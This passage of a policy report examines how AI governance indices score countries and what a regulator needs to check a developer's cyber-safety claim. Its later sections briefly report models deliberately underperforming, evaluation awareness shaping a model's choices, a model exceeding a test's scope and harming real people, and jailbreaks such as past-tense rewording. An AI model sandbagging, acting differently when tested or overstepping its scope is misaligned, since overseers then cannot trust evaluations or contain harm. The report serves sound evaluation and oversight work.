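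The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine how the improper changes had come about. The firm's lawyers Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) presented their findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed staff to change China's data, as the Press Herald reported. Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role, according to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The World Bank (2021) discontinued *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021.

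None of this shows that anyone has altered an AI index under pressure. Honest mistakes can also move a ranking about as far as deliberate changes. Oxford Insights' corrections to its 2025 edition moved the Philippines by six places, compared with seven for China in Doing Business. The Doing Business case still undermines a common reason for trusting one compiler over another. Mandon chose the IMF's index over Oxford Insights' mainly because a multilateral institution faces more scrutiny than a private consultancy. The World Bank is also a multilateral institution, and the governments it ranked are its shareholders. Publishing the underlying data and the reason for each score seems a better safeguard than the compiler's reputation. Shortly before the ranking ended, the Bank's managers promised to do this.

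### From indicators to one number

Indicators come in different units, so a compiler usually converts them to a common scale before averaging. The IMF uses min-max scaling:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the sample, so the lowest country scores 0 and the highest scores 1. Suppose an index counted regulators' engineers and the numbers ranged from 0 to 200. A regulator with 20 would score 0.10. If the country with 200 dropped out and the next largest regulator had 40, the same 20 engineers would score 0.50. Even a regulator with three engineers would score 1 if all the others had fewer. A scaled score therefore shows where a country stands relative to the others, but not whether its regulator has enough staff.

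The compiler also has to choose weights, and averaging with equal weights can still make some indicators count more than others. The IMF averages the indicators in each of its four dimensions, then averages the dimensions, with equal weights at both steps. Each of the ten indicators listed under digital infrastructure makes up 2.5% of the total, while each of the two under regulation and ethics makes up 12.5%. Executives' opinion of commercial law thus counts five times as much as the number of broadband subscriptions because its dimension has fewer indicators.

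Missing data can increase an entry's weight further. The IMF withholds a dimension's score only if fewer than a quarter of its variables are available. The regulation and ethics dimension has only two entries, so a country could lack one and still receive a score. A single perception-based entry would then supply a quarter of the country's total.

As a check, the IMF recalculated the index with principal component analysis, which sets weights according to how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. This suggests that the scores don't depend much on the choice between these weighting methods. But reweighting the same 29 indicators can't add information about AI regulators that they lack.

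The plain mean also lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. The two countries below are hypothetical.

| | Infrastructure | Skills | Innovation | Technical oversight | Plain mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Country B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The plain mean of the four scores is 0.70 for both countries. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root, is about 0.52 for Country A (the fourth root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Anyone who saw only the plain means would think the two countries were equally prepared, although Country A's regulator may be able to do little more than read what a developer sends it. Excellent broadband might make up for mediocre skills when a country is adopting AI, but it doesn't help a regulator find out whether a model can break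 into a network.

The choice of mean also affects what governments have reason to improve. Country A could raise its technical oversight from 0.1 to 0.2 or its infrastructure from 0.9 to 1.0. Either would lift its plain mean to 0.725, so a minister who wanted a higher ranking would choose whichever was cheaper. With the geometric mean, better oversight would raise the score to 0.62, while better infrastructure would raise it only to 0.53.

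A geometric mean also has drawbacks. One zero reduces the score to zero, and min-max scaling gives the lowest country on each indicator a zero. A geometric mean also does less to reveal weak oversight when oversight is one indicator among many. A country with 0.9 on nineteen equally weighted indicators and 0.1 on technical oversight would have a plain mean of 0.86 and a geometric mean of 0.81, and few readers would notice the weakness from either score. Publishing the oversight score separately would be simpler, if someone has measured it.

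### How far the indices disagree

If the indices measured roughly the same thing, they should rank countries in roughly the same order. Levy Yeyati tested this by correlating their scores. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores move together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The average correlation across five leading indices was 0.47, and adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered it to 0.33. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 22% and 11% for these averages.

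The averages hide a wide range. The Government AI Readiness Index and the IMF's index had a correlation of 0.93, whereas Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which emphasises investment and commercial innovation, had almost none (0.05) with the OECD's measure of digital development. Some countries' ranks depend heavily on the index used. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart. China came first out of 40 in the AGILE Index and 32nd out of 138 in the Global Index on Responsible AI. This may be because the AGILE Index gives credit for a country's level of AI development, which a human-rights index like the Global Index has no reason to do, though some readers will suspect the AGILE team, which is based in China, of favouring its own country.

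Much of the disagreement between the indices is legitimate, because they are designed to measure different things. Comparing only their governance scores, which Levy Yeyati's appendix reports separately, is a fairer test of whether they agree.

| Governance scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index (governance and ethics) and IMF (regulation and ethics) | 0.85 |
| Government AI Readiness Index and Global Index on Responsible AI (government frameworks) | 0.76 |
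| IMF and Global Index on Responsible AI (government frameworks) | 0.73 |
| AGILE Index (governance instruments) and IMF | 0.31 |
| AGILE Index (governance instruments) and Global Index on Responsible AI (government frameworks) | 0.27 |
| AGILE Index (governance instruments) and Government AI Readiness Index | 0.15 |

The correlation of 0.85 may result from similar inputs to the two indices, which would make it weaker confirmation than it appears. According to the Portulans Institute, the older three-pillar version of the Government AI Readiness Index, which Levy Yeyati used, scored governance partly on regulatory quality and accountability. The IMF uses government effectiveness and accountability. These are all general measures of how well a state works, and they probably come from the same World Bank family of indicators. Two indices that share a source will tend to agree even if the source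 doesn't measure anything related to AI.

The low correlations for the AGILE Index need similar care. The index covers only 40 countries. Most of them are also in the other samples, but the mix of countries differs, and Levy Yeyati warns against directly comparing correlations from different samples. The editions also date from different years, between 2023 and 2025. AGILE's instruments score correlates somewhat more strongly, at 0.60, with the Global Index's measure of government actions. Still, 0.15 is very low for two measures that are both meant to describe how a country governs AI. A government checking whether its AI rules were strong could get quite different answers from the two.

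### The case for composite scores

Compilers can reasonably reply that the alternative is often no data at all. The IMF assembled its index for 174 economies from figures that eight institutions had already collected, without visiting regulators. Fukuyama's agency-by-agency measures would take years even in one data-rich country. For a development agency deciding which of a hundred governments might need help, a rough comparison from existing data may well be good enough.

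Levy Yeyati, despite his criticisms, proposes his own composite index as a baseline to show policymakers where their country falls behind its peers. He would pair it with a more flexible assessment that each country adapts to its priorities. Mandon predicted each country's IMF score from its economic complexity, a measure based on the range and sophistication of its exports and research. He then identified countries that beat both their predicted score and the typical score for their income group, including Ghana, Rwanda and Viet Nam. Other governments with similar resources could study what these countries did. For this kind of search, wide coverage matters much more than precise ranks.

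Composite scores also attract political attention, which detailed technical reports rarely do. Levy Yeyati notes that Saudi Arabia's national strategy for data and AI aims to rank the country among the top 15 in AI. He worries that governments "invest for the index", putting money into strategies and showcase institutions because compilers count them. In *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group considers the lessons of the Doing Business ranking highly relevant because governments use many other global indicators in their reforms. Political attention could be useful if compilers counted different things. If an index published the number of engineers at each regulator, a minister who cares about her country's rank would have a reason to hire more of them, but also a reason to reclassify other staff as engineers.

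## Two 2026 assessments that come closer to the question

Two assessments from the second half of 2026 exclude most factors that are irrelevant to an AI regulator, such as broadband, exports and the opinions of business executives. Both cover tests of AI models. One looks for evidence of what countries have done, while the other examines what their laws and policies provide for.

### Tiers instead of averages

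The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assesses how well prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. The conference became an international organisation in July 2022 and is based in Beijing (China Daily, 2025). Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (China Daily, 2025), led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Zeng's team also produces the AGILE Index. The writing group came from Zeng's institute, two Chinese universities and the conference's staff.

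Dozens of outside experts contributed text or comments, including people from the British Standards Institution and from the AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. The companies' involvement is relevant because countries earn credit on some indicators for what their companies publish, though nothing suggests that these companies influenced the choice of indicators.

The assessment has six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination. These are divided into 22 secondary indicators and 130 yes-or-no items, and the assessors made 3,120 judgments in total. They used public information and recorded the publisher, title, date and web address of the evidence. For laws and institutions, they assessed what was in place on 31 August 2026. For actions such as enforcement,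 they accepted records from January 2024 onwards.

The assessors then gave each country a tier on each secondary indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Each tier has its own conditions, and the assessors worked down from S until they reached a tier whose conditions the country met.

Under this rule, a government can't make up for a missing law by doing well on the other items, so its tier can differ a great deal from its average score. Incident reporting, for example, has six yes-or-no items. A country that meets all of them except the legal duty to report incidents would score 83% on a simple average, but it gets Tier B because Tiers S and A both require that duty. A country that has only the legal duty, an official reporting channel and a published record of an incident that officials handled would score 50%, but it gets Tier A.

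The assessment doesn't combine the tiers into country totals, and it lists countries alphabetically within income groups. It states that the sample "should not be interpreted as a judgment or ranking" of any country's capacity. For each indicator, it reports how many countries reach Tier S or A, which it describes as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the results that matter most for checking safety claims. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a model fail or cause harm.

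| Indicator | Countries in Tier S or A | One way to reach Tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and risk assessment | Nearly half | A national research body or programme, an official research report since 2024, and either dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk |
| Independent verification and compliance review | Over 40% | A recognised certification scheme, which can be voluntary, and one published finding |
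| Red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety auditing | Under 40% | Published red-team results and published system-level results from domestic institutions |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and an official record of an incident since 2024 |
| Control over deployment | About a fifth | A requirement for approval, licensing or filing, arrangements for suspending a system, and an actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction since 2024 |

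With 24 countries, "over 40%" means at least ten, "under 40%" means at most nine, and a quarter is six. So at least one more country has stable arrangements for independent verification than for red teaming and auditing. This is odd, because a regulator could hardly verify the claim about cyberattacks without red-teaming the model or having someone else do it. It is probably because the conditions for Tier A differ so much between indicators that the percentages are hard to compare. Two of the lowest shares are for indicators that require a public authority to have dealt with a particular incident or restricted a particular system.

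### How a certificate counts as verification

Indicator 3.3, on independent verification, has six items. One is whether the government has established or recognised a scheme for evaluating or certifying AI, "including voluntary schemes". Another is whether a competent authority or an official programme has published a conclusion about a specific AI system or organisation since 2024. A country that meets both gets Tier A.

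A government might recognise a voluntary scheme that certifies how companies manage AI. If a firm that makes hospital scheduling software is certified and listed in the official directory, that one entry is enough for the tier under the rules. The country would qualify even if its regulator had never examined a frontier model and a frontier developer had declined to take part in the scheme.

The certificate may be useful to hospitals that are considering the software. But a management-system certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling AI, such as assigning responsibility and reviewing risks. It doesn't show what a particular model can do. A developer could hold one, follow every procedure and still be wrong about whether its model helps with cyberattacks.

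A country can also qualify for Tier A without published findings if its laws require certain AI systems to undergo an outside assessment before use and continued supervision afterwards. The assessors count EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy, so a single EU law could in principle put three of the 24 countries in Tier A.

Tier S is considerably harder to reach than Tier A. It requires a legal duty of outside assessment before use, a certification scheme or national accreditation, continued supervision and at least one published finding. A country that meets all the conditions has a working system for checking some kinds of AI. The AI being checked could be medical devices or recruitment tools, because none of the conditions refers to frontier models. The headline figure of over 40% also combines Tier S with Tier A.

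### How a developer's own tests count as national capacity

Red teaming, system-level evaluation and auditing, indicator 2.3, is closer to what a regulator would have to do. It has four items:

- published red-team results for specific models or systems, from domestic institutions
- arrangements for assessing safety before deployment
- published results of tests on whole systems or agents, also from domestic institutions
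- official guidance on how to red-team or evaluate models

The first and third are enough for Tier A. With the second as well, a country reaches Tier S.

The conditions don't require a domestic institution to be a public body or to be independent of the developer. The sources listed for the indicator include reports from safety institutes, but also "corporate model cards, system cards and safety reports", which developers publish about their own models. The forty-page report in the cyber case contains red-team results for a specific model, so it would qualify if the developer made it public. The same tests could also satisfy the third item, because the model acted as an agent when it carried out a series of steps against a simulated network. The developer's home country would then be in Tier A because of the document that its regulator is supposed to check.

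This can reverse the order of the two hypothetical countries with identical laws. Suppose neither country requires assessments before release or has official guidance on testing. The regulator with twenty engineers published none of its five tests, while a large developer in the country with two lawyers voluntarily publishes detailed reports. The country with two lawyers then gets Tier A for red teaming and auditing, and the one with twenty engineers gets Tier D.

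Counting developers' tests doesn't show whether anyone else can check them. It is still reasonable to count companies, because the assessment is meant to measure how well prepared a whole country is, and its stated scope includes businesses, research institutions and the public as well as government. A country whose developers test their models is probably safer than one whose developers don't, other things being equal. It also has people who know how to run such tests, and a regulator might hire some of them.

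In the same report's chapter on cooperation, the World Internet Conference acknowledges that outsiders can't easily tell from corporate statements alone whether a company has fully implemented its safeguards. It proposes three levels of verification: reviewing a company's commitments and compliance records, testing how the model behaves, and using technical methods such as hardware attestation, in which chips supply evidence of what they have been running. It also recommends that evaluators separate a model's underlying harmful abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards, and that they retest after corrective action. The tiers make none of these distinctions, so a company's statement about its own tests can earn the same "yes" as an outside test of the model's behaviour.

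This may be fixable without collecting new data. The assessment recorded who published the evidence for each judgment, so the "yes" answers on red teaming could be sorted by whether they rest on tests by a public body, by an independent tester or only by the developer, giving three percentages instead of one. The World Internet Conference (2026) said in March that it planned an annual series of these reports, so a later edition should be able to include this breakdown.

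### Records of action and missing records

For other purposes, the method is more careful than those of most readiness indices. For items on implementation, the assessors required a record of an action, on the principle that "adoption of a rule is not equivalent to implementation". A law that allows an authority to suspend a dangerous system counts for one item, and an actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction counts for another. The finding that only about a fifth of countries have stable control over deployment is therefore informative.

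The assessors also excluded general cybersecurity and data protection rules that don't explicitly mention AI, so a country can't get a good tier for AI rules just by having a strong privacy law. They based their judgments on primary sources such as laws and official announcements, and used news coverage only to find leads.

The assessment states that a "no" means only that the listed sources contained no evidence of an arrangement, which may exist anyway. The tiers don't reflect this uncertainty. The regulator that kept its five tests secret gets the same "no" for published results as a regulator that tested nothing. Readers therefore can't tell which countries might be in the wrong tier.

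Small numbers also limit some comparisons. In the assessment, high-income countries are better prepared overall, and eight upper-middle-income countries are at about the same level as a combined group of three lower-middle- and low-income countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). On a dimension with three secondary indicators, such as verification and compliance, this combined group has only nine tier ratings, so changing one moves its result by 11 percentage points.

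### Scoring the law itself

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar and colleagues, August 2026) examines what a government's official documents provide for and disregards what companies do. It covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Prabhakar and colleagues chose these eight jurisdictions to cover different levels of technical capacity and styles of governance, and they caution that the eight don't represent governments in general.

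An evaluator scores a "portfolio" of laws, strategies, guidance, institutional mandates and budgets, as it stood on a stated date. This stops anyone from judging a country by its most impressive law, or from adding a favourable document after seeing a poor result. The assessment describes each jurisdiction's computing power, national income and talent only as background, so a government gets no points for having large data centres.

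The framework has 25 criteria in five categories, and most criteria are divided into sub-criteria. The evaluator scores each sub-criterion from 1 to 5 by comparing the portfolio with five written descriptions, called anchors, and choosing the highest one that fits as a whole. The evaluator must cite the provision that supports each score. The table shows paraphrased anchors for two sub-criteria relevant to checking safety claims.

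| Score | General meaning | Independent audits | Resources and expertise of the oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2 | Minimal or vague | Encouraged but not required | The need acknowledged, without a commitment |
| 3 | Basic or partial | Required for some high-risk uses | Some resources, too few for the mandate, and a general reference to expertise |
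| 4 | Substantial or clear | Required for most high-risk uses | Dedicated funding or a significant budget, and a requirement for technical, legal and ethical expertise |
| 5 | Comprehensive | Required for all high-risk uses and strongly encouraged for others | Large, protected, long-term funding, high-level expertise, and plans to recruit, keep and train staff |

These anchors address regulators' resources much more directly than the older indices do. A regulator with two lawyers and no budget would score poorly on resources, even if the law were otherwise good, as long as official documents showed its staffing and budget. A separate sub-criterion covers the oversight body's independence from political and corporate influence and its legal authority, including powers to investigate.

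The anchors cover auditors' access to models less well. Prabhakar and colleagues write that the criterion for red teaming and auditing considers whether reviewers have enough independence and access to do the work, but none of its anchors mentions access. A law could require independent audits for every high-risk use, limit auditors to ordinary queries of the customer version, and apparently still earn a 5 for audits. The audit anchors are also based on high-risk uses rather than models. A law that required audits of all frontier models but not of AI in hospitals or power grids might get only a 3, although it would be more useful for checking the cyber claim.

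The framework also separates how detailed a rule is from whether anyone has to obey it. The paper illustrates this with the only scores it gives, which are for legal status and force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which is detailed but voluntary, would get 2. The paper stresses that these scores, which cover single documents on one sub-criterion, don't measure overall quality. Scoring the eight complete portfolios is described as the next step, so there are no results yet to compare with the older indices.

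### When the evidence is missing

Prabhakar and colleagues handle missing evidence differently from the World Internet Conference. A sub-criterion scores 1 if a defined search of the documents supports the conclusion that the provision doesn't exist. If the evaluator can't tell, perhaps because a document is unavailable or nobody can translate it reliably, they mark the sub-criterion "not scorable", leave it out, and increase the weights of the others to compensate. They also report the share of sub-criteria scored.

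Suppose a criterion has four sub-criteria, three of which score 4, while the fourth concerns a budget that the government doesn't publish. Treating the budget as absent gives an average of 3.25, while marking it as not scorable gives an average of 4, with 75% coverage. Marking it as not scorable is fairer to a country whose records are hard to obtain or translate. It could also reward a government for hiding a weakness, since an inadequate budget lowers the average only if it is published. A careful reader would notice the gap from the coverage figure, but someone who looked only at the total probably wouldn't.

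The total has the familiar problems of averaging. By default, each category counts for 20%, and criteria and sub-criteria have equal weights within their groups. The weight of one sub-criterion in the total is the product of three weights. For the oversight body's resources and expertise, which is one of four sub-criteria under one of six criteria, this is:

0.20 × 1/6 × 1/4 ≈ 0.0083

A government that went from the lowest score to the highest on this item would raise its total by 4 × 0.0083, or about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The paper acknowledges that the distance between adjacent anchors may not be equal, which makes small differences in an average even harder to interpret. It recommends starting with the category and criterion results and treating the total as a summary.

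Nobody knows yet whether two evaluators would give the same scores. They could easily disagree about whether a budget is "significant" or a mandate "clear", particularly if they come from different legal traditions. The paper suggests having evaluators score each portfolio independently, measuring their agreement before any discussion, and keeping the original scores on record.

### What the law provides and what anyone has done

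Prabhakar and colleagues state that their framework judges policy as written. They note that a carefully drafted law can score well even if nobody enforces it properly, and that a public institution that works effectively without detailed published rules can score badly. Even their "effectiveness and feasibility" category covers the provisions that make implementation possible, such as a clear mandate and adequate funding, so a law that funds a regulator generously could earn full marks for resources before the regulator had hired anyone.

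The two hypothetical countries would therefore get the same score unless an official budget or staffing commitment revealed the difference. The five tests by the twenty engineers wouldn't count. The World Internet Conference would count those tests if the regulator published them, but it would also count a developer's tests.

| What a regulator needs | World Internet Conference | Prabhakar and colleagues |
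|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | Yes: statutory powers, and whether an authority has used some of them | Yes, on paper: authority to investigate and impose penalties |
| Technical staff at a public body | Indirectly: public budgets, training for civil servants, a national safety research body | Yes, on paper: funding and required expertise |
| Access to models | No specific item | In the description of audits, but not in the anchors |
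| Record of testing a model | Yes, but a developer's own tests can count | No: actions and outcomes are outside its scope |

A researcher could combine the two assessments. All seven countries in the framework are also among the conference's 24, and the EU's rules apply to three others. For each country, the researcher could find the provision that gives a named public body the power to test models, then look for a record that the body has used that power. A match would be much better evidence than either assessment provides alone, but it wouldn't show which version of the model the testers had, how long they had it or whether their test was any good.

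## What it takes to check a safety claim

In the hypothetical cyber case, the developer concluded that its model cannot give meaningful help with a serious cyberattack, based on two break-ins in fifty attempts and the customer version's refusals. To reach its own verdict, a regulator must take several steps, each of which requires particular staff, access, computing or time.

### Making the claim precise

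Nobody can test that conclusion until "meaningful", "help" and "serious" are defined. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) do this by specifying an attacker, a method and a target. They count help as dangerous if it lifts the attacker to a higher tier of skill, for example from technical non-expert to cybersecurity apprentice. They suggest starting with the least sophisticated attacks that could do unacceptable harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

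They also separate inability from control. An inability claim holds even if someone removes the safeguards, while a control claim holds only as long as the safeguards work. The developer's report runs the two together: the break-ins are evidence about inability and the refusals are evidence about control. A regulator could replace its conclusion with two statements:

- Without its refusals, the model raises a technical non-expert's chance of breaking into an ordinary company network within two days by less than 20 percentage points.
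- The customer version gives usable help in response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with hacking.

The numbers make the claim testable, but 20 points may still be too much. The template from Goemans and colleagues does not set an acceptable level of risk, because that is a value judgment that also depends on the model's benefits. They prefer thresholds stated in words because they think numbers would suggest more rigour than the field has.

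This step requires people who know how attackers work, someone with the authority to decide how much risk is tolerable, and perhaps a few weeks. It doesn't require computing or access to the model. A regulator without these people has to accept the developer's definition of danger.

### Listing what has to be true

Engineers in safety-critical industries write this kind of reasoning down in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that engineers keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system. Its main benefit for a regulator is that it exposes the assumptions between a test result and a conclusion about risk. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three for tests of existing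 models, which would read as follows in the cyber case:

- Coverage: breaking into company networks represents the attacks that matter, and the developer hasn't overlooked a worse one.
- Validity of the test: people who fail on the simulated network would also fail on a real one.
- Elicitation: the testers drew out the model's full ability.

Each of these can fail. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks the model does badly. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know what to test for. A public body has an advantage if its national cybersecurity agency will advise it. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so for those Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. They concede that harm could arrive faster than the response,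 and that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. A developer can't withdraw a model that it has published for download.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish a list of their assumptions and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, they want development halted. Since they think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, the rule might stop a great deal of work. The list would be useful even without the halt, because a regulator with few staff could use it to decide where to look first. A regulator that has no experts in cyberattacks has to trust that the developer chose a fair test.

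### Getting the right model for long enough

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers can do with a model, what they know about it and how long they have it. The table paraphrases the paper's three types of model access.

| Type of access | What testers can do | What it adds in the cyber case |
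|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning | Shows whether the model can explain or carry out an attack, if the developer supplies a version without refusals |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind the model's words and some of its internal activity, and train it further on their own data | Gives more accurate estimates, and shows what some extra training in hacking would bring out |
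| White-box | See and change all of the model's internal states, and inspect its safety filters directly | Can reveal abilities that no request brought out, and weak points in the filters |

Evaluators can learn a good deal from black-box access if it includes the right version of the model. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had cyber safeguards disabled when it ran OpenAI models against its hardest simulated network (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Testing through an ordinary customer account is much less informative. The model refuses some requests, usage limits keep the samples small, and testing can't begin until the model is on sale.

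Developers have reasonable worries about giving testers more access. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities behind a model's words can help someone work out its size and design, and that a malicious tester could use a version without refusals to plan an attack. They think developers could deal with most of these risks by using precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, work on the developer's premises and connections that keep the model on the developer's servers. Better access also benefits developers, because testers who can repeat their runs and see the context are less likely to overstate a danger.

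The regulator has to keep its tests secret too, so Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which neither side sees the other's material. Anthropic and AISI have tried such an environment, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

Developers can give a regulator's testers very different amounts of information about a model. A developer could simply assure the regulator that its internal results don't conflict with the regulator's findings, as OpenAI once did for METR. It could also describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over complete transcripts. Only the transcripts would show, for example, that a step limit had cut short many of the model's fifty attempts at a task.

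The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the regulator tested.

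Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version comes too late for some risks, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release. It recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo is taking steps to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound.

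This step mostly takes lawyers to negotiate the terms and security specialists to protect what the developer hands over. If the regulator can't get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, it has to trust that the refusals aren't hiding an ability. It also has to trust that customers will get the same model if it can't confirm which one it was given.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

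A model's first attempts at a task often understate what it can do. Goemans and colleagues describe a thorough effort to correct for this. Testers improve the model's instructions and tools, build software that lets it work through many steps, and train it on examples of successful attacks. They repeat this on practice tasks until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little improvement.

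If testers skip this work, a negative result is weak evidence. Suppose that before testing, the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. Let d be the probability that the test reveals the ability if the model has it, and assume that the test never gives a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the ability despite a negative result is:

0.3 × (1 − d) / [0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7]

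If a thorough test that would reveal the ability nine times out of ten (d = 0.9) finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 30% to about 4%. If a hurried test with d = 0.3 finds nothing, the chance falls only to 23%. Both results would appear in a report as "we found no evidence of the ability". In practice nobody knows d. A regulator can get a rough idea by checking whether its methods bring out an ability that it already knows a model has, though success with one ability doesn't guarantee success with another.

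How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. Moderate elicitation may be enough for a claim about non-experts. But a state's hackers might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that no regulator has, so Goemans and colleagues suggest setting cautious thresholds. A model may also deliberately underperform. Goemans and colleagues treated this as a hypothetical risk in 2024, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, reports that researchers have since observed it in experiments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects a test, because it may behave differently in real use. Anthropic's investigators found that such suspicion shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,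 2026).

Elicitation takes several weeks, enough computing power to train the model further, and engineers who build AI agents for a living. These engineers are probably the hardest staff for a public body to hire. Without them, the regulator has to trust that the developer's engineers kept trying after the results began to look reassuring.

### Running the tests

To check the first statement, the regulator could have two groups of technical non-experts attack the simulated network, one with the model and one without. If 10% would succeed without the model, a study with about 60 people per group has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 680 people per group.

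Suppose six of the 60 people without the model succeed, and nine of the 60 with it. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 17 points. This result supports the first statement, because 17 is below 20. It does not support a claim that the model gives no help, because the data are also compatible with help that nearly triples a non-expert's chances.

Goemans and colleagues consider such experiments expensive and difficult, partly because volunteers may lack a real criminal's determination. They also note that an attacker could turn the model into an agent and let it work alone, so the regulator should run automated attempts too. These are cheap once a suitable network exists. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building AISI's hardest network, and that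 the fastest successful run took five hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A regulator that started building such a network only when the model arrived would not have it ready within 20 business days.

The test network also has to be well isolated, or the regulator could cause the kind of harm it is trying to measure. In an earlier AISI test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

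The second statement needs different statistics, because the regulator hopes to see no failures at all. Let p be the true share of requests for which the customer version gives usable help. If the requests are independent, the chance that n of them produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

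(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Fifty requests without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. To back a claim of under 1 in 1,000, the regulator needs about 3,000 requests without a failure. If one request fails, the regulator needs about 4,700 in total. A model that meets the standard could still easily fall short in this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 requests without a failure.

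Three thousand single requests take little computing, although someone has to judge whether borderline answers are usable. Three thousand full attacks on a network would cost $150,000 and take almost 16,000 hours of running time if each matched the cost and duration of Faisal's fastest run, and most would probably cost more. The regulator would therefore have to run many at once.

The requests must also differ from one another. Suppose the regulator reaches 3,000 by sending 30 requests 100 times each, and the answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction reduces the effective sample to:

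3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

The upper bound is then about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed rate. A developer could still truthfully report "3,000 tests without a failure." A regulator that lacks a statistician, or can't afford a large sample of its own, has to trust the developer's estimate of how rare failures are.

### Judging the safeguards

Even if a model refused all of 3,000 varied test requests, that wouldn't show that its refusals can stop a determined attacker. The 3/n calculation treats the test requests as random draws from the requests the model will receive in use. Attackers instead choose wordings that seem likely to work, learn from each refusal and reuse whatever succeeds.

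Suppose that one phrasing in a million defeats the model's refusals. A random sample of 3,000 phrasings has about a 0.3% chance of including it. But once an attacker finds it, it may work almost every time, and he can publish it for others to use. Some effective phrasings are simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewriting a harmful request in the past tense could get around a model's safety training. Persistence also works. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, someone who sends 3,000 random requests has a 95% chance of getting usable help at least once, by the same formula that gave the regulator its confidence.

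A better measure is how much effort skilled people need to defeat the safeguards. AISI records how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

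In the cyber case, suppose two experts get around the refusals after seven hours. The regulator would know that the refusals stop casual users and delayed these two experts by about a working day. It would not know how long the next expert would take, and anyone who copied the method could get around the refusals immediately. The second statement could therefore be true for ordinary requests even if the refusals gave the public little protection from a serious attacker. That protection would then depend largely on whether the first statement, which concerns the model without its refusals, is true.

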